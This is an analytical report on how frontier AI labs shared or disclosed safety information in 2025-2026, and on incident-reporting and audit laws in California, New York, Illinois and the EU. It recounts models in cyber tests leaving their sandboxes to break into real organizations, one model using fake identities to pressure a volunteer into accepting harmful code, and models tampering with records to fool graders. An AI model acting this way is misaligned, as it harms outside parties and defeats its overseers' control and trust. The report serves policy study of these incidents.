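A lab can also try to damage a rival's reputation directly. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without the safety report that leading labs usually publish. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak and Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks publicly criticized the omission. In August, xAI published a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests.

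The timing is consistent with peer criticism having prompted the change, but xAI faced plenty of other criticism that summer, so the cause is hard to know. Publishing one document is also a modest concession. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has reviewers grade the leading developers. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows xAI falling from fourth place to seventh and receiving a failing grade. Any improvement in the company's conduct due to the public rebuke wasn't enough to keep up with its competitors.

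Companies' scores on the index vary widely. OpenAI leads in risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral were among those that failed, and Mistral came last. The grades reflect how companies manage and disclose risks in general, so they are weak evidence of what a lab tells its rivals in private, and a company can rank well without sharing the jailbreaks it has found.

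Competitors' behavior can also weaken a norm. According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. A lab concerned about its reputation worries mostly about standing out, so it worries less when other labs are doing the same thing.

### Agreeing not to publish

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated in withholding details of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies, working separately on unreleased models, had found the weaknesses. In a joint statement that each company posted on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they were restricting access to the findings and would not publish their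 methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said that the public was in no immediate danger and that newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up the chance to publish first. Breaking widely used cryptography would be a striking demonstration of what a model can do, and the first lab to publish the details would get most of the credit. The two companies also rarely issue joint communications, as AFP observed in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

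A promise not to publish is much easier to enforce than a promise to share, because Anthropic would know the same day if OpenAI published its attack, but might never know if OpenAI found a new jailbreak and said nothing. In the earlier model, the chance of detecting a broken promise not to publish is close to one, so even fairly impatient competitors can keep such an agreement.

The labs also had reasons besides reputation to hold back. The government was closely involved, and publishing a working attack might have brought legal trouble as well as public anger. Still, the labs did not do everything officials reportedly wanted. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to suspend their cryptography research, and the statement argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

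The statement also leaves open whether the two labs showed each other their findings. Each may have dealt mainly with the government and agreed with its rival only on what to say in public. Because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders can't judge how "promptly" they reported the weaknesses.

### A standards body run by the leaders

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed the most ambitious plan for cooperation, an organization funded mostly by industry that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held several working meetings on a standards body from July onward, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with the other two companies.

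By late September the project had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its planned tasks. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify what the labs must do to fulfill their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or who could join.

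The reporting rules and the auditors probably matter most for information sharing. Common rules for describing incidents would let a lab compare its failures with those of other labs, if it were allowed to see theirs. Certified auditors could make it riskier for labs to withhold information. But the reported plan does not settle whether members would receive each other's reports.

The Authority's enforcement powers are also still undefined, and it would operate without government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA, by contrast, can fine and expel firms, and it answers to a federal regulator. Without the power to fine or expel members, the Authority would resemble the medieval merchants' judge, who could record bad conduct but relied on others to act on the record.

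The three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and as of early December it was apparently still a plan.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta does take part in looser arrangements, including the Frontier Model Forum and the voluntary White House Accord of September 29, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. It seems to object more to a body with authority over its models than to talking with competitors. Meta's rise in the safety index also suggests that a company can improve its own practices while opposing common standards.

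Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting the largest companies decide what those are and who gets a say (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

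Gomez has a stake in this, since Cohere competes with these labs and would find costly rules harder to bear. But the plan gives his complaint some merit. The Authority would itself define which models are advanced enough to need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be covered in the first round, though they could later become subject to rules the three founders had written. The founders might therefore share more with each other, while smaller companies complied with the rules and learned much less. Opening the incident reports and the rule-writing to any developer that accepts the standards would answer part of the objection.

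### How much reputation explains

Fear of regulation could account for some of this cooperation. The labs planned the Authority during a year in which every major developer had reported cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and visible self-regulation might head off stricter laws. But this doesn't look like a simple attempt to keep the government out, because the three companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight. They turned to a private one after a draft executive order stalled, and the White House reportedly told them to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved. They may have expected to influence federal rules, though, and uniform federal rules can suit large companies.

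Fear of regulation also explains public cooperation better than private cooperation. Legislators can give labs credit only for what they can see, such as a new standards body or a published cross-test. They learn almost nothing about a jailbreak that one security team quietly passes to another. If the Forum's private exchange is as active as its update implies, its members must have some other reason to share.

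Personal ties may be one reason developers share information. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers still move between the two companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI's dangers, had worked at both. Researchers from the two companies have also written papers together, and Bowman and colleagues thanked three OpenAI employees for making the 2025 tests possible. Sharing is easier between people who know each other because they can find the right contact quickly and trust that a warning is genuine.

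These ties also create reputations, but for individuals rather than companies. A researcher who may apply for a job at a rival next year has a reason to treat its staff fairly, even if her employer would gain by saying nothing. This effect is limited because researchers usually can't release confidential findings without their managers' approval. Shared history also didn't prevent the API dispute, and the two companies' chief executives remain rivals.

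Commercial interest most clearly explains why developers cooperate against copying. Commercial interest and the industry's collective reputation may also explain part of the jailbreak exchange, even if no lab fears exclusion by its peers. The fairness of the 2025 tests is harder to explain without each company's concern for its own reputation, since each had something to gain from making the other look worse.

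The public record therefore supports a limited role for reputation. It seems to help labs behave fairly once they have agreed to cooperate, and it may have pushed xAI to publish a document. No lab is known to have lost access to shared information because it withheld its own. Such a case could easily have stayed confidential, but without a known one, it is impossible to tell whether the threat of exclusion has any effect.

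The Forum intends to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members, which may provide a better test. Some of these developers will have fewer personal and business ties to the leading labs, so they would have to earn trust mainly through what they contribute. If the Forum reported how many warnings each side sent and received, it could show whether contributing more leads to receiving more, without revealing any jailbreaks.

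## How one lab's disclosure prompted others in 2026

Disclosing an incident exposes a lab to more legal risk than sharing almost any other information. Yet between July 21 and August 5, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each announced that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during safety tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, also reported that models in one of its tests had targeted real people and organizations.

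All of these tests measured how well a model can hack. The testers asked it to break into a simulated network and switched off some of the safeguards a released product would have, to find out the most it could do for an attacker. In each case, a model went beyond the simulation and acted on the real internet.

### From Hugging Face to Anthropic

The first known victim was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. AI agents entered part of its systems between July 11 and 13, and its staff stopped them without knowing whose they were. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then it had also reported the incident to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

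The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. After an internal alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff found evidence on July 20 that their own models were probably responsible. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

These dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, which also describes earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent access the internet without permission. After an alert on June 27, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. There is no public sign that it warned other labs.

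Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, citing OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had gained access to real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, affecting three organizations. In the most serious case, Claude accessed several hundred rows of real data in a company's database. The earliest intrusion happened in April.

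Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the review and had identified all three intrusions by the second. On July 27, it notified its testing partner and tried to contact the three organizations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. It published its findings on July 30 and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews.

### One tester, several labs

The testing partner was Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Irregular builds simulated networks for several leading labs. In Anthropic's tests, a configuration error left the machines online, although the models had been told in their instructions they had no internet access.

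On July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that the same thing had happened with its models. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on August 4. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular and confirmed it on August 5, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Meta did not name the model or the victim but promised a full account later.

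Irregular published its own account on August 14, after its customers had spoken. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of three intrusions in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" and of making several break-ins sound like one, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular gave no total and declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026).

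UK AISI's case did not involve Irregular. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would work under the same conditions as a human attacker. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

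ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) adds a case at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and warns against treating the incidents as one repeated failure, because the controls failed in different ways.

Anthropic kept looking, and in September it disclosed a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January but which it discovered only in August. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. As in the first three cases, a misconfiguration had left the model online.

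| Case | Who found it | Who heard before the public | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own models a week later | Hugging Face, July 20 | One day after OpenAI made the link |
| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic | Irregular and two victims, July 27 | Six days after discovery |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | Irregular | OpenAI, July 29 | Six days after OpenAI heard |
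| AISI's test | AISI | GitHub, which hosted the software project, and OpenAI | Seven days after discovery |
| Meta model in Irregular's test | Irregular | Meta, date unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's fourth | Anthropic | Unknown | About a month after discovery |

The labs published quickly once they knew. Finding the problem took much longer, about seven months for Anthropic's January case.

### No known legal duty

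California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The site also reported that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases. AISI's report does not mention a duty to publish.

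Snow's answer on the Hugging Face breach may not be final. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in July that the law arguably did not apply, partly because nobody yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Some kinds of deception by a model can trigger a report. In late August, OpenAI disclosed that models had sometimes tampered with records of their work to fool the automated graders. But the law also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet.

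No lab is publicly known to have filed an incident report under SB 53, but one could have done so without outsiders finding out. The reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect, and the first official summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

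### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

OpenAI could not have warned Anthropic in time to prevent the January and April intrusions, because the first trouble OpenAI has described came in May. Later cases might have been avoidable. Anthropic found its three intrusions within two days of starting to look. If OpenAI had told other labs in late May or June that its agents were getting online, a similar search might have exposed Irregular's error weeks earlier. It is impossible to say how many break-ins that would have prevented, because Meta has not published the date of its case and Anthropic has dated only some of its own.

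OpenAI could share only what it had understood. Its on-call staff saw signs of trouble in June but let the test continue, and its incident managers did not realize what the agents were doing. A warning to rivals at that stage would probably have been vague.

The AISI case is a better example of a missed opportunity. By July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. The actions AISI later reported began the next day. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27, while AISI's test was still running. A warning to AISI that day might have ended the test sooner, but AISI's report doesn't mention one from Anthropic.

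A private warning might also have changed nothing. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach on July 21, and AISI still gave its models open internet access a few days later. AISI has since admitted it was too slow to reconsider this practice as models improved. A private warning would have helped only if it had been more specific or alarming than the public announcement.

The one private channel known to have worked was through Irregular, the tester. Irregular had an obvious reason to check its other clients' tests and could tell them the results without an agreement between competitors. Anthropic's post of July 30 and OpenAI's of August 4 don't mention the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three labs belong, though it may have helped behind the scenes. Irregular asked for clearer ways to coordinate across organizations, including rules agreed in advance for sharing transcripts. OpenAI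 promised to bring together labs, testers and national AI institutes.

### What disclosure cost

By August 4, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all material relating to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). OpenAI said it would take the request seriously, according to Pardesi and Dey's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general also opened an investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, who did not accuse OpenAI of malice, called for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’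 in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. Republicans and Democrats also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down, restrict or suspend their models. Ted Lieu, a Democratic sponsor, cited the recent break-ins when he urged Congress to pass it in 2026, according to StartupCafe.

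Lawsuits from the victims were another risk. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any affected organization was considering legal action, and none answered. Irregular drew public criticism, but two of its customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, said they would continue to work with it.

Arnold and Llerena had warned that companies which volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's experience is weak evidence for this, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and OpenAI would probably have faced much of the trouble anyway. Anthropic's case would be a better test, because the two victims it contacted had not known about the break-ins, and officials might never have learned of them otherwise. But the attorneys general's letter and Alabama's subpoena both went to OpenAI, so neither shows that Anthropic faced more scrutiny for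 disclosing.

Disclosure can also benefit a lab by showing customers that its model is capable enough to break into a well-defended company. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) described an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of AI models' hacking abilities, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. It is reasonable to suspect some boasting, but OpenAI was also seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026), so a story about agents out of control was a risky way to advertise. Boasting explains the other disclosures less well. Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic techniques, and Irregular wrote that the main target was so poorly protected that most frontier models could easily break into it.

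### Why the labs disclosed

OpenAI's first disclosure owed a lot to the victim, Hugging Face. When OpenAI called on July 20, Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. They would probably have identified OpenAI themselves before long, so the company gave up little by going public, though it deserves some credit for speed.

OpenAI and Meta learned of their later cases because Irregular discovered a common cause, which also partly explains why they published them. Once Anthropic had named Irregular on July 30, reporters had reason to ask which of its other clients were affected. The owners of the websites knew what had happened or would soon find out. Sources described Meta's case to the news outlet The Information in more detail than Meta did. By early August, any lab that had used the faulty test and stayed silent risked having others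 reveal its involvement.

Expected legal duties are a less convincing explanation. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It had opposed a stricter predecessor of the law in 2024. The request suggests that OpenAI expected tougher rules and wanted to influence them. But OpenAI made it after the disclosures, and a future duty to report would not have forced any lab to reveal past incidents. Existing legal pressure probably mattered more. OpenAI had just received the attorneys general's letter when it published its second set of cases, and the company would have looked very bad if the attorneys general had found those cases themselves.

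Anthropic's report of July 30 is the best evidence that reputation motivates disclosure. No law required it, Irregular hadn't found the error, and the victims Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed. A lab that cared only about avoiding blame could have left the transcripts unread. Anthropic may simply have wanted to fix a dangerous fault, but it could have done that privately.

Publishing also let Anthropic describe its incidents in its own way. It commended OpenAI for coming forward, then listed how its own incidents differed, including that its own review had found the problem and that its models had not broken out of a sealed environment. It could make that comparison only because OpenAI had disclosed first. Admitting a failure is easier for the second lab than for the first, because the second stands out less and can also show that it handled the failure better.

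Fear of exposure could still partly explain Anthropic's decision. After July 21, any lab had to consider that a victim might trace an attack back to it, as Hugging Face was close to doing. Once Anthropic had contacted three organizations and an outside tester, it could no longer count on secrecy.

Concern for its reputation did not lead OpenAI to disclose everything either. OpenAI let two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its agents' behavior, but had them agree not to assess its safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they could study the period from July 7 to 13, while Mission Local reports that the period started on June 26. Either way, they could not examine the warnings from May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking of a German website that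 month, which Reuters later linked to its agents.

The episode shows that competitors will sometimes report serious failures when the law doesn't require it, and that one report can prompt a search that finds others. It doesn't show how often this happens, because outsiders can't distinguish labs that found failures and kept quiet from labs that found nothing or never looked. Shortly after the Hugging Face breach, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had nothing to report, and Meta made a report of its own within about two weeks.

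Conditions in the summer of 2026 were also unusual. Hugging Face had made the first breach public, officials and reporters were watching, and several labs shared a tester that knew about their failures. Anthropic's fourth case is some evidence that disclosure can continue after the initial alarm, because it involved a January intrusion that outsiders apparently knew nothing about. But a lab has less to gain by hiding what is in its records if it expects an outsider to read them, and by the time Anthropic found this case, it had already said it was arranging for METR to review the earlier incidents with access to all the transcripts.

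## What reporting and audit rules require

The labs that disclosed their models' break-ins in the summer of 2026 had no known legal duty to do so, even though California and the European Union already had incident-reporting rules in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also be the first state to require yearly outside audits. The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary, but its signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

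| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Voluntary |
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California | Similar to California; audits only for large developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Six signatories |
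| What they disclose | Critical safety incidents, risk summaries, safety framework | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus audit findings | Serious incidents, safety framework, a report on each model | Nothing to outsiders |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | The company's own board |
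| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 30 days for audit findings | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None for incidents |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year | No full audit; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | No, but promised |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports and internal risk summaries | Largely as in California | Redacted parts of the audit report | Trade secrets and other sensitive information | Audit findings, unless the company publishes them |
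| What reaches other developers | Yearly anonymized summary; published frameworks and model reports | Yearly reports by the new office; published frameworks | Redacted audit reports | Published summaries, where needed to manage risk | Regular meetings on standards |

### California's incident reports

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents". The act recognizes four kinds:

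- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

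A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

These definitions leave out much that other labs would want to know. If a thief copied a lab's most powerful model, the lab would not have to report it unless someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. A model that breaks into a company's database and reads customer records is also outside the definition, unless it deceived its own developer in the process. Most near misses don't count either, since three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The act's whistleblower protections use a somewhat wider definition, which covers stolen weights even if the theft leads only to property damage, but they don't require the company to report anything.

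The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a lab that seldom reviews its test records may never discover an incident it would have to report. Even though Anthropic was looking, it took about seven months to find its January intrusion.

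The report can be very short. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. Even if a rival lab could read the report, the lab might not learn how to find the same fault in its own systems.

In practice, rival developers can't read the report, because it is exempt from public-records requests and they are not listed as recipients. The state may forward it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets and security.

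Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and these summaries are confidential too. For each new model they release, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outsiders took part in them, though they may redact trade secrets and security details.

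Only the Attorney General can enforce these rules. Civil penalties can reach $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't.

### Optional audits in California

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it sets no minimum for that use. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting after a delay to let the small auditing industry grow. The Legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill.

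In September 2026, California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 will allow only auditors on a state register to assess the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. Senate Bill 813 adds an optional, higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organizations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that a developer benefits from an audit under Senate Bill 813 because a court may consider it in a lawsuit over harm from the model.

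OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing.

Nine days after signing the bills, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed up their implementation. The order cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security. The state must now publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027 and complete key work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also asked experts whether the law should place auditors inside frontier labs, and whether companies should have to report more kinds of incidents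 in which they lose control of a model.

The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency or limit how AI is used to design its successors. These are proposals, so SB 53's narrow definition remains law until the Legislature changes it.

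### New York's shorter deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, objecting that the original lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, bring the act much closer to SB 53. The final version drops the outside audits in earlier drafts and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

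New York's RAISE Act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A company that operates in both states will therefore have to report most reportable incidents to New York well before California's 15-day deadline. The wording in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the contents of a report are almost the same as in California.

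A shorter deadline gets officials involved sooner, but they may learn less at first. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own models. A lab that has to report within three days may know that something went wrong but not why. Other labs would benefit mostly from the later explanation. California lets developers amend a report when they find out more, but doesn't require them to.

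New York also has a stronger administrator. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will house a new office for the act, and large developers will pay for its work. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to write and enforce rules as broad, so the department may eventually require more than the act lists. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the office can accept federal reporting standards in place of its own. California's emergency office has a similar power, which could spare companies from reporting the same information to several governments.

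### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows California's model in most respects. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies the yearly audit as the act's main departure from that model. Audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

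The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including its required safety framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. As Wilson Sonsini explains, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form. The developer may set security and confidentiality conditions.

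Unlike an incident report, an audit doesn't require something to go wrong first. If such an audit had covered OpenAI in 2026, the auditor could have asked why staff let a cyber test continue after the alert of June 27. But the auditor only assesses a company against the law and the company's own framework, so a lab with a modest framework can pass more easily than a lab with an ambitious one.

The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the audit report. It must also send both to the Illinois emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

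Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them. An audit requirement in one state is enough to have this effect, because a lab can't easily have its Illinois safety practices audited and keep separate ones elsewhere.

### The European Union

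The EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

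The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, or show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the Code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

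These reports contain far more than California's. They cover the chain of events, the likely causes and what the company has done in response. They should also include related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. These rules rarely mention near misses, and even here a company need only include them if they seem connected to a serious incident.

The European definition also fits the events of summer 2026 more closely. If OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report would have been due by July 25, five days after OpenAI made the connection. Whether the duty applied is debatable, since the Act covers models on the European market and the break-ins happened during tests. A California state official said the same event fell short of that state's reporting threshold.

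The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. It doesn't require a full audit. The company must give the AI Office a detailed report on each model but need only publish a summary, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

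Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California. The Commission can also demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. On paper, a lab that stays silent about a serious incident therefore risks the most in Europe.

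### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on pressure rather than legislation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and designates no agency to supervise the companies, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

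The Accord sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

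The Accord's audit provision covers the summer's break-ins more directly than SB 53 does, but the auditor reports to the board, and the company doesn't have to tell anyone outside about them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean result may mean something quite different from another's.

On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it plans to introduce the controls on its models. The companies must set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month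 before the standards they would check are due.

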